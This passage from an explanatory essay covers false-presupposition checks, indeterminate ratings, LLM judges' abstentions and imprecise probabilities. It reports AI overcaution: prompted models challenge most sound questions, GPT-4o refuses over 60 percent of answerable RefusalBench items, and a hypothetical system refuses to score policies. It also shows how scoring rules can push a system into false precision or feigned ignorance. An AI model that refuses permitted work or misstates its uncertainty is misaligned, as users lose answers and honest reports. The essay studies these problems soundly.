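A simpler remedy is to tell the model to point out false assumptions, but when Wagner tested this on two models, it made them object more often and gave them little or no help in deciding when to object. The test used 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound ones. Without special instructions, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly objected to a false presupposition. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it objected to 74 percent of the questions with false presuppositions, but also to 57 percent of the sound ones. It once objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", though Neosporin is one. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, objected to 76 percent of the questions with false presuppositions and 78 percent of the sound ones.

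Wagner then used the probe to pick out the most suspicious 35 percent of questions and sent the instruction only with those. Llama now objected to 42 percent of the questions with false presuppositions and 14 percent of the sound ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges aimed at a false presupposition rises from 56 to 75 percent, a useful gain but well short of the rough tripling in precision that Wagner describes.

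A model can also correctly object to a presupposition for the wrong reason. Wagner used a program to compare Llama's objections with the corrections in CREPE, and only 53 percent of the explicit objections to false presuppositions matched. Some of the others were probably good corrections in different words, but some replaced one false statement with another.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off across several methods, four benchmarks and five model families. Their hardest benchmark was Cancer-Myth, a set of patient questions based on common myths about cancer. A language model wrote the questions and physicians checked them. In one question, a relative of a child with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, asks about guide dogs, as if the child were certain to go blind. The table gives results for Gemini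 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, when it had no documents to consult.

| Method | False presuppositions fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
| List the presuppositions and check each one | 57% | 63% |
| First decide whether there is a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
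| Use a prompt tuned only on false presuppositions | 97% | 21% |

The prompt tuned on both kinds of question offers the best compromise, but it still misses half of the false presuppositions.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the models correct lists of presuppositions, so the models only had to judge each one true or false. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 percent of the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. It did better on Syn-QA2, a benchmark built by swapping names in true statements from a database, rejecting 93.7 percent of the false presuppositions and accepting 76.3 percent of the true ones. Letting the model reason at length first lowered its acceptance of true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth from 31 to 21 percent.

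Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject presuppositions they cannot verify. The instructions given to the models probably encouraged this, since a checker could answer only "true" or "false" and could not suspend judgment. A checker that treats everything unproven as false will tell many people that something real does not exist.

### How many challenges would be right

False challenges matter more when false presuppositions are rare, and most benchmarks contain far more false presuppositions than ordinary conversation does. Wang and colleagues estimated the real rate by labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They judged that about 13 percent had a false presupposition.

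Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question that, for simplicity, has exactly one presupposition, and that 130 of these presuppositions are false. Gemini 3 Flash checks each presupposition with web search, and the system challenges the question whenever the result is "false".

| | With its accuracy on Cancer-Myth | With its accuracy on Syn-QA2 |
|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions challenged, out of 130 | 125 | 122 |
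| True presuppositions challenged, out of 870 | 600 | 206 |
| All challenges | 725 | 328 |
| Share of challenges that are right | 17% | 37% |

In general, the share of challenges that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*))

where *b* is the share of questions with a false presupposition, *s* is the share of false presuppositions that the checker rejects, and *t* is the share of true ones that it accepts. Even with its better accuracy, on Syn-QA2, nearly two thirds of the system's challenges would be mistakes. Wagner's results lead to similar figures. At the same base rate, 16 percent of Llama's challenges would be right if it always received the instruction to look for false assumptions, and 31 percent if the probe decided when to send it.

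Real questions often have several presuppositions, and each one gives the checker another chance to err. If each question had two and the checker judged them independently, it would accept both presuppositions of a sound question only 58 percent of the time (0.763 squared). With the accuracy from Syn-QA2, the share of challenges that are right would fall from 37 percent to about 25 percent.

The 13 percent figure is uncertain. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 8 and 21 percent, and the two people who labelled each question disagreed about 15 of them. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where people asking questions know less. If 25 percent of questions had false presuppositions, as in CREPE, 57 percent of challenges would be right at the accuracy measured in Syn-QA2, and 32 percent at the accuracy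 measured in Cancer-Myth.

Whether so many false challenges are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wang and colleagues score replies from 1 to 5 and weight sound questions and false presuppositions by how common they are. Answering directly scores best on this measure, but the measure treats a point lost on a sound question the same as a point lost on a false presupposition. On Cancer-Myth with web search, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 29 percent of false presuppositions when it answered directly and 91 percent with the prompt tuned on false presuppositions. The tuned prompt also led it to reject or needlessly question about a third of the sound questions. Based on the study's scores, the tuned prompt would do better than answering directly if points lost on false presuppositions counted a little over three times as much. That weight seems reasonable for a patient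 about to refuse treatment because of a myth, but probably not for someone asking how many passengers a railway carries.

### Stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model Wagner tested has 14 billion parameters, and Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds for models of 70 billion or more. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, but their other models had around 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

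The available comparisons suggest that better models catch more false presuppositions without objecting to more sound questions. On CREPE, when the models answered directly without documents, Llama-3-8B fully corrected 16 percent of false presuppositions, Qwen2.5-7B 20 percent, the newer Gemma-4-E4B 42 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 70 percent. All four answered at least 97 percent of the sound questions normally. Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between catching false presuppositions and accepting sound questions when they compared methods of using the same model, but a more capable model can improve on both.

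Gemini 3 Flash still did much better on some benchmarks than on others. These are its results when it answered directly with web search:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | False presuppositions fully corrected | Sound questions rejected outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-QA2 | Database statements with names swapped | 89% | 8% |
| (QA)² | Search engine queries | 82% | 0% |
| CREPE | Reddit | 70% | 0% |
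| Cancer-Myth | Common myths about cancer | 29% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash also marked the replies, including its own. Wang and colleagues compared its marks with those of three people and found them at least as reliable, but left Cancer-Myth out of that comparison because it requires medical expertise.

Some of Syn-QA2's questions ask for a number, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Few people would believe a year given in reply, because the presupposition is obviously false. But a patient who already believes a myth about cancer would not notice the false presupposition in a question based on it, and the model accepted false presuppositions most often when they were such myths.

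If 13 percent of questions had false presuppositions, the direct answers on Syn-QA2 would produce about 116 correct challenges and 70 mistaken ones per 1,000 questions, so 62 percent of the challenges would be right. The corresponding figure for the same model's separate true-or-false check is 37 percent. For a model this capable, adding a separate check can give worse results than letting it answer directly.

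A related problem is noticing flaws in documents supplied with a question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions and documents altered to create six kinds of flaw, including false premises. A model had to refuse and give the right reason. The best result was 73 percent with a single document and 47 percent with several. GPT-4o answered only 4 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 percent of those it could have answered. Larger models did no better overall, and neither did models that reasoned for longer.

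Documents can also mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4.

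## Ratings that have no single correct value

The second check is whether the scale has one correct value for the thing being rated. A request for a rating can fail this check even if it assumes nothing false.

### How a scale can fail

Ratings most often lack a single correct value because the instructions are unclear. In case B, the person asking about the congestion charge could fix this by saying what she means by "effective".

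Some properties also have borderline cases, however clearly the person explains what she means. If she asks whether a fall in traffic was substantial, 40 percent clearly counts and 1 percent clearly doesn't, but competent English speakers could classify 12 percent either way. Writers often call this problem *vagueness* and keep *ambiguity* for terms with several distinct meanings, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for both. A term can have both problems. "Harmful" might mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and even if somebody specifies emotional harm, some cases will be borderline. Borderline cases usually leave a choice between neighbouring scores, such as 6 and 7, while different meanings can lead to scores at opposite ends of the scale.

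Sometimes the scale does not apply to the item. Suppose a reviewer has to rate the factual correctness of a hundred chatbot replies, and one of them is "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." The reply contains no errors, which might justify full marks, but it also makes no factual claims. This comes close to failing the first check, because rating the accuracy of a reply's facts presupposes that it has some. The problem is harder to notice than a missing congestion charge, though, because the rating makes sense for nearly every other reply.

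A system can test for all of these by working out the score under each reasonable reading. If the scores are 8, 8 and 7, the unclear wording hardly matters and the system can answer "8". If the scores are far apart, or if no reading gives a score, the system should not give a single number.

### Three scores and their average

In case B, the charge would score 8 for traffic, 5 for revenue and 1 for air quality. The average is 4.7, which rounds to 5. Most readers would take a 5 to mean that the charge was moderately effective, which is true only of the revenue. A city where the charge did moderately well on all three measures would also get a 5, though its results were different. A council that wanted cleaner air and copied any scheme with a score of at least 4 would copy one that did almost nothing for the air.

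Averaging also takes a side, because it adds a fourth reading, on which the three aims matter equally. The score would be 6.5 if traffic had 70 percent of the weight and the other two aims had 15 percent each, and 2.1 if air quality had 80 percent and the others had 10 percent each. Different weights can produce any score from 1 to 8. If a council has agreed on its weights, it can reasonably use the result, but a system that picks the weights itself has made a policy decision for the council.

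A better argument for a single number treats the person's meaning as one more unknown fact. Suppose the system thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she means traffic, a 30 percent chance that she means revenue and a 10 percent chance that she means air quality. The weighted average is

0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4

The probability-weighted average, 6.4, has the smallest expected squared error, but it is wrong by more than a point whichever meaning the person asking had in mind. An answer of "8, if you mean traffic" has a 60 percent chance of being what she wanted, and if she meant something else, she can see at once that it doesn't apply. She may also not have chosen a meaning yet, in which case there is no intended meaning to assign probabilities to.

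A range would mislead her in a different way. She would read "between 1 and 8" as a sign of thin evidence and expect more data to narrow it. But the data are already good, and the range includes 3, which is not correct on any of the three readings.

### What forced choices conceal

Companies now use language models as judges to rate the output of other AI systems for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. To test a judge, they usually ask several people to rate the same items, reduce those ratings to one "correct" rating per item, and count how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can lead a company to choose the wrong judge when raters think two answers are reasonable but the form accepts only one.

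Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Twenty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 50 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If the rating form allows only one answer and those 30 split evenly, 35 people answer "toxic". Now suppose two automated judges each rate the same comment 100 times, and we compare them.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Answers "toxic" when forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" |
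|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Judge X | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge Y | 35 | 65 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

Judge X matches the people's opinions exactly, but when forced to choose one answer, it says "not toxic" whenever both seem reasonable. Judge Y never regards both as reasonable. On forced choices, only Judge Y looks perfect. But a moderator might want to remove any comment that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic. Under that rule, the moderator would remove this comment based on the people's ratings or Judge X's, but leave it up based on Judge Y's.

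Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover raters' full opinions from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. A yes-or-no question needs only one extra option, such as "maybe", which raters are told to choose whenever both answers are reasonable. A scale from 0 to 10 has 2,047 possible combinations, too many to list on a form. The alternative is to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, which the researchers call a *response set*. In case B, the response set would be 1, 5 and 8.

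Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the most extreme case, judges chosen using forced choices performed 31 percent worse than judges chosen using response sets.

In one example from the study's preprint, the best judge depends on information that forced choices cannot provide. In a collection of online comments, one of the recorded answers combined "not toxic" and "hard to say". The researchers did not know how many people who gave this answer would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. If none would have, decisions based on Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings matched those based on people's ratings 61 percent of the time, and decisions based on Mistral Small's matched 6 percent of the time. If 40 percent would have, the figures were 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 100 percent for Mistral Small. Both models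 are old, but a newer model would not remove the problem, because it comes from the form.

A clearer task also requires fewer ratings. In the preprint's simulations, one rating per item on a task with an option for every combination was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task that lacked some of those options.

Asking a model for the same rating repeatedly does not reliably show whether that rating has a single correct value. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate each of a large number of replies ten times. Ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50 percent of the time. Some of this variation may reflect different readings of "good", but some is noise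 from the random way models choose words. A model could also settle on the same reading every time, and its ratings would then be stable without being the only correct ones.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest replacing the single rating with an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. This makes the ratings repeatable and often better at picking the preferred of two replies. For an indeterminate rating, however, it has the same defect as the average in case B. A model that gave 50 percent probability to an 8 and 50 percent to a 2 would report a 5, and so would a model that was certain of a 5. The list of probabilities would distinguish the two, so a developer who uses this method should keep the list.

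### What is lost when a model picks a meaning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a language model settles on one meaning of a term that people can legitimately interpret in several ways, bypassing the processes people would normally use to discuss and contest it. In one of their examples, an Iowa law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts", and in 2023 a school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue rather than review each book by hand.

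They divide the possible harms into three levels. One is the person's own thinking, where a ready answer removes a reason to deliberate. They cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument about American law schools. Before one ranking became dominant, applicants visited schools, read about their missions and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, they could rely on the ranking instead of asking what "best" meant to them.

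The answer can also be defective. It may leave out reasonable alternatives or push a borderline case into a definite category. It may also replace the person's reasons with the model's criteria while appearing neutral, which the paper calls *normative smuggling*. A bare 8 for the congestion charge would do this, because it would be based on traffic with no acknowledgment that people could disagree about what matters.

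The remaining harms affect whole communities. When people reuse a model's answer as data, the definition behind that answer becomes the default. Leaving a term undefined can also hold a coalition together. Drivers who want emptier roads, campaigners who want cleaner air and a treasurer who wants money may all support an "effective" congestion charge, and a single official score could set them against each other.

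Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle the meaning of open terms. They think language models are different because so many people consult them, because users tend to treat the output as final, and because nobody can appeal it as they could a court's ruling. They accept that a model must often pick one meaning to be useful, and object only when doing so causes one of the harms they describe. They support their claims about these harms with examples and analogies, but do not measure how often the harms occur.

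A transport ministry might have to rank twenty congestion charges by Friday, with money to support three. If an AI system refuses to score any of them because "effective" has several meanings, the ministry will still rank them, perhaps by whichever figure is easiest to find. Its staff may deliberate no more than they would have with a score.

The system could instead give each charge three scores, labelled traffic, revenue and air quality. The ministry would see the alternatives, the system would not be presenting its own priorities as neutral, and somebody would have to decide which score to sort by. Most of the argument against an unlabelled score therefore has little force against labelled ones. The harms to communities are harder to prevent, because people drop the labels when they copy a number into another document, and even three scores leave out aims that nobody thought to list.

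Ambiguity can be useful when people can see and adjust to one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Shiffrin's argument that some vagueness helps even in traffic law, since removing signs and road markings can make drivers slow down and watch one another. Someone who finds a score in a spreadsheet can't adjust in this way, because they can't discuss the score's meaning with whoever chose it.

### Offering a way out

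People also answer questions that they cannot have an opinion about, if the question leaves them no easy alternative. In a survey described in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents whether the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer "don't know" as an option. The share fell to roughly a tenth or less when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on the matter.

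Strictly, this question fails the first check because it presupposes that the act exists. But an invented name also lets people supply their own meaning. Someone who dislikes government spending and guesses that a "Public Affairs Act" increases it can sincerely say that the act should be repealed, in which case the survey records her opinion about her guess.

Automated judges also decline to give a rating when allowed to, but rarely. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had five judges rate seven sets of essays, dialogues and replies on ordered scales, with "Cannot assess / not applicable" as an extra option. Three of the judges were language models. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

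| Judge | Times it chose "not applicable" | Of these, on recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 28 | 17 |
| Decider | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 14 |

Each judge rated well over 3,000 items and abstained about 1 percent of the time or less. Most of these abstentions concerned one criterion, whether a chatbot could recover from its own errors, which the judges applied to 25 dialogues. If a chatbot makes no errors, the dialogue contains no evidence of how well it recovers from them.

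On this criterion, Jev mostly abstained where people did. Crowd workers, usually five per dialogue, could also answer "N/A". They did so in 23 percent of their ratings, mostly noting that the chatbot had made no error. Jev abstained on all seven dialogues with at least two "N/A" answers, seven of the eight with one, and three of the ten with none. It gave the other eight dialogues the lowest rating, and people rated each of them higher.

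Jev also abstained on the correctness of eight replies from an AI assistant. Seven had few facts to check, including "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help.", a list of wacky superpowers and three messages of emotional support. The eighth named real breweries in Arkansas, so Jev could have checked it. The people who rated these replies had no way to abstain, and they gave six of the eight the top mark for correctness. A high score can therefore mean that a reply's facts were right or that it had no facts to check.

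Rao and Callison-Burch also ran a version of Jev that could not abstain. Their published counts imply that it matched the human rating on only 3 of the 28 items on which the first version had abstained. It matched none of the 17 that concerned recovery from errors, compared with 56 percent of the other ratings in the same set of dialogues. However, the human ratings are a poor standard for these items because the researchers dropped the "N/A" answers before averaging. With the answers of most people who saw no errors removed, neither the average nor Jev's forced rating is a good measure of the dialogue.

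The wording of the option may matter. In two further sets, the judges decided whether chemistry answers and medical advice met yes-or-no criteria. They could answer "cannot assess", which the instructions defined as insufficient evidence and told them to use rarely. No judge chose it for any of the 1,225 items. The judges may have been following the instruction, or few items may have deserved that answer, since the material was different too.

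In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared abstention by nine language models and ten physicians. Both groups marked short answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Under the guidelines, the physicians were to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently.

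| Rater | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51 percent of all answers. The two that abstained more often, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, also agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The two models' abstentions therefore seem to reflect a general tendency to abstain more than the difficulty of the questions.

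The physicians' abstentions do not show that the models should have abstained too. A neurologist may abstain on a question about childhood illnesses that a paediatrician would find easy, but a language model does not specialise in this way. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained and still agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 88 percent of answers, about as often as one physician agreed with the majority of the others. Philipp and colleagues excluded the physicians' abstentions from this comparison, so it leaves out the answers that the physicians felt least able to judge.

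Abstentions also meant different things in the clinical study and the dialogues. A physician abstained because she didn't know enough to judge, which belongs to the fourth check, while a judge's "not applicable" for a flawless dialogue indicated a defect in the rating task. A single box for both would hide this difference, so designers of rating tasks should provide separate options, much as Statistics Canada uses separate symbols for missing figures.

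### A model's rating of its own wellbeing

Suppose a user asks a language model to rate its own wellbeing from 0 to 10. People disagree about whether this question has an answer and, if it does, what the scale would measure.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests of the model, includes interviews by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. In these interviews the model said that it was doing reasonably well, if it was the kind of thing that could do well or badly. But its views on whether it was conscious changed dramatically with the context, and simple prompts could make it confidently assert or deny that it was. Anthropic was not confident that the model's reports about itself revealed anything meaningful about its welfare. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the model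 put the probability that it was conscious at 15 to 20 percent, but expressed doubt about the figure's source and validity.

A rating of 7 would presuppose that the model has wellbeing, which nobody has established. Its meaning would also depend on whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences or of getting what one wants, and theories disagree about this. Someone who holds the second view might think that a model could have wellbeing without being conscious, so the 15 to 20 percent estimate for consciousness is not the probability that the rating makes sense. Even if everyone agreed on a theory, a 5 could mean a life that is neither good nor bad, or one as good as the average person's.

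Combining the uncertainty with the rating would make the answer worse. If the model multiplied a 7 by a 20 percent chance of being conscious, it would report 1.4, which most people would read as misery. A rating of 1 for a congestion charge that probably never existed is also wrong, because most people would read it as a judgment that the charge was bad.

In the interviews, the model answered that it was doing reasonably well if it had welfare at all, which at least makes the condition explicit. An AI system should first tell a user who wants a number that nobody knows whether it has any welfare to rate, and then that the scale has no agreed meaning.

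Researchers can still use the ratings. If they ask successive versions of a model the same question about its wellbeing, in the same words, and the average rating falls from 7 to 4 after a change in training, they have a reason to investigate what the change did. They can treat the ratings as data about the model's behaviour without accepting any of them as a correct measure of its wellbeing.

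## Evidence too thin for a single number

The third check is whether the evidence supports a single number. Case C passes the first two checks, because the person asking has defined the scale and traffic in the city fell by some definite percentage. But three days of counts are compatible with many percentages, so the system can't justify choosing one.

### Two coins

Suppose somebody has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair. Another coin comes from a workshop that makes biased coins, and nobody knows which way it is biased or how strongly. A system that must give a single probability of heads on the next toss will give 50 percent for either coin. For the fair coin, thousands of tosses support that figure. The workshop coin's true chance of heads might be 20 or 85 percent, but the system gives 50 only because it has no more reason to expect heads than tails.

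As with the ten sealed boxes, the difference appears when someone asks about several outcomes at once. The chance of two heads in a row is 25 percent with the fair coin. With the workshop coin, it is 33 percent if the system treats every bias as equally likely, and 50 percent if it assumes the workshop makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins. The system has no evidence that favours either assumption.

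An *imprecise probability* is a range or set of probabilities, used when the evidence does not single out one. The range for the workshop coin landing heads might be 0 to 100 percent. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) call the attitude to the fair coin indifference and the attitude to the workshop coin ignorance, and point out that a single probability cannot distinguish them.

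A defender of single numbers can answer that the system could give a probability distribution over the possible biases, which would be very different for the workshop coin and the fair one. This works if the evidence favours one distribution. But the two assumptions about the workshop are two different distributions, and the system has no reason to choose one over the other.

### The argument for ranges

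A single number can be right even when evidence is thin. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, yet a credence very near 50 percent is clearly right. He contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to rely on when estimating the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Answers of 18, 54 and 91 percent all seem arbitrary, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent is tempting.

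The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is the correct response and not just a human limitation. In a passage Elga quotes, he says that people with ambiguous or incomplete evidence ought "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". A faster computer with the same evidence about the bag would be no better able to choose between 18 and 54 percent.

### Elga's two bets

Elga himself rejects ranges, because he thinks nobody can explain how a rational person would act on one. He imagines someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is the range from 10 to 80 percent, and offers her two bets on the rain, one right after the other. She knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money, and won't change her opinion about the rain in between.

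| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain if rain is 10% likely | Expected gain if rain is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

With a single probability *p* for rain, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is attractive if *p* is below 0.6 and bet B if *p* is above 0.4, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. For the person with the range, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so it seems she may take or leave each one. But then she may refuse both, which leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains.

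She could avoid this by betting as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. Elga objects that the range then serves no purpose. If the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it is also too vague to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that wins $100 if it rains.

Another proposal is that her range narrows when she acts, so that refusing bet A commits her to thinking rain is at least 60 percent likely. Elga replies that putting on a raincoat would then be enough to make her expect rain. He also considers the proposal that when she refuses bet A, she forms a plan to accept bet B. But when she is offered bet B, its consequences are the same whether or not bet A ever existed, and she cares only about those consequences.

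Some defenders of ranges, including Isaac Levi, one of the first philosophers to develop the idea, accept that a rational person can refuse both bets. A better reply is that she can look ahead. Suppose she always chooses the option whose worst expected result is best, and knows she will keep doing so. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, whose worst expected result is a $7.50 loss, and end with nothing. If she accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5. She therefore accepts both. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against this rule, and credits the point to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele also argue against him that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

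Even if Elga were right, his conclusion would give an AI system little reason to give single numbers without comment. He argues that a perfectly rational agent has a precise credence, but he allows that the same evidence may permit several such credences. One rational system could then say 30 percent and another 60 percent about the same bag. A user who hears only one of these figures will probably think it is what the evidence shows. A system may need a precise credence to place its own bets and still have good reason to tell the user that other figures are equally defensible.

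### White's coin

The rule that defeats Elga's argument sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, a drawback he notes in the errata. A puzzle that Roger White published in 2009 shows how this can happen.

A woman gives an obscure claim a probability range of 10 to 80 percent. A friend who knows whether the claim is true covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on tails. Before the toss, her probability for heads is exactly 50 percent. The coin lands with "true" facing up. This means it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so she must now give both the same probability. If she keeps her range for the claim, her probability for heads spreads from 50 percent to the range from 10 to 80. If "false" had landed facing up, it would have spread to 20 to 90. White finds it absurd that she should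 lose her definite opinion about a fair coin whichever word she sees. He thinks she should have divided her credence evenly from the start, giving the claim 50 percent.

Suppose she can buy a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If she decides before looking, she expects to gain 10p. After she looks, the lowest probability of heads in her range is 10 or 20 percent, so by the cautious rule she refuses the ticket. She would therefore pay up to 10p not to see the coin, contrary to Good's theorem about free evidence.

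Joyce accepts that her probability for heads should spread. Once she has seen the word, the claim is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so her uncertainty about the claim applies equally to the toss. This seems to describe her evidence correctly, and the fault may lie with the cautious rule. White's remedy of dividing credence evenly also has a problem, because it requires choosing what to divide. For the workshop coin, two even divisions gave 33 and 50 percent for the same pair of heads.

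### Why no score rewards an honest range

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but developers have no equivalent score for training a system to give honest ranges. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

The Brier score illustrates the difficulty. A forecaster who says "50 percent" loses 0.25 whether or not it rains. Suppose a designer adds the option to report "between 40 and 60 percent", also with a fixed loss. If that loss is 0.20, a forecaster with a precise credence anywhere between about 28 and 72 percent expects to lose less by pretending to be unsure and reporting the range. If the loss is 0.30, a forecaster who really is unsure does better by saying "50 percent", whatever the weather. If it is 0.25, she has no reason to prefer either report.

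Letting the loss for reporting a range depend on whether it rains does not help. Whatever the two losses are, either somebody with a precise credence has an incentive to report the range, or some single percentage does at least as well as the range whether or not it rains.

A developer who trains a system with a score based only on its report and the outcome therefore cannot make reporting honest ranges the system's uniquely best policy. Depending on the score, the system will learn to sound more precise than its evidence allows or to feign ignorance. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalised version of the theorem to argue that Joyce cannot hold, as he does, both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they may be imprecise.

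The theorem concerns people who have no precise probability to report, so it does not affect some ranges. For example, a person who says they are 80 percent confident that traffic fell by between 4 and 19 percent has given an ordinary precise probability about a quantity. A standard rule for scoring such intervals gives one penalty point for each percentage point of width, plus ten for each percentage point by which the true figure lies outside. People do best under this rule by reporting their honest intervals.

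In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) get around the theorem by including the person who will use the forecast. She tells the forecaster that she will turn the range into a single probability, act on it, and pay the forecaster a share of her earnings. If she always used the midpoint, a forecaster who believed "20 to 60 percent" could just as well report "30 to 50", since both have a midpoint of 40. So she randomly chooses how much weight to give each end of the range after hearing the report. With three quarters of the weight on the lower end, "20 to 60" becomes 30 percent and "30 to 50" becomes 35. Because the forecaster cannot predict the weights, only the honest range does best on average.

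The proof assumes that the forecaster uses the same weights to judge her own prospects. A cautious forecaster who judged them only by the worst case might still misreport. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work.

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary score but asks for more than one forecast. The forecaster lists every probability she would be willing to report. If she is willing to report a figure whenever it is best according to at least one probability in her set, her list reproduces the set exactly. This can matter when the set has gaps. Suppose one expert gives two events probabilities of 40 and 20 percent, another gives them 60 and 80 percent, and both think the events are independent. Averaging their distributions gives each event a probability of 50 percent, but it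 also makes the first event 56 percent likely if the second happens, a connection neither expert believes in.

The result depends on how the forecaster chooses. If she picks the forecast with the best worst case, she reports a single number under the Brier score. That number is 50 percent if her range includes it, and otherwise the end of her range nearest to 50. Someone who believed "20 to 60 percent" would give the same answer as someone who knew that the coin was fair. Schervish and colleagues also construct another strictly proper score under which her neutral answer would be about 58 percent, so even a figure that looks neutral can come from the scoring rule. Their method also elicits beliefs that somebody already has, and does not produce a reward for each range, which training requires.

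### Asking language models for ranges

A developer can ask a model for a range without training it to give one. Yang and colleagues prompt a model for the lowest probability it considers plausible and the highest it considers defensible for each possible answer. The lowest probabilities must total no more than 1, and subtracting their total from 1 gives an overall measure of imprecision. With two possible answers, the measure is 0.1 if each has a lowest probability of 0.45, and 0.8 if each has a lowest probability of 0.1. The model may think the two answers equally likely in both cases.

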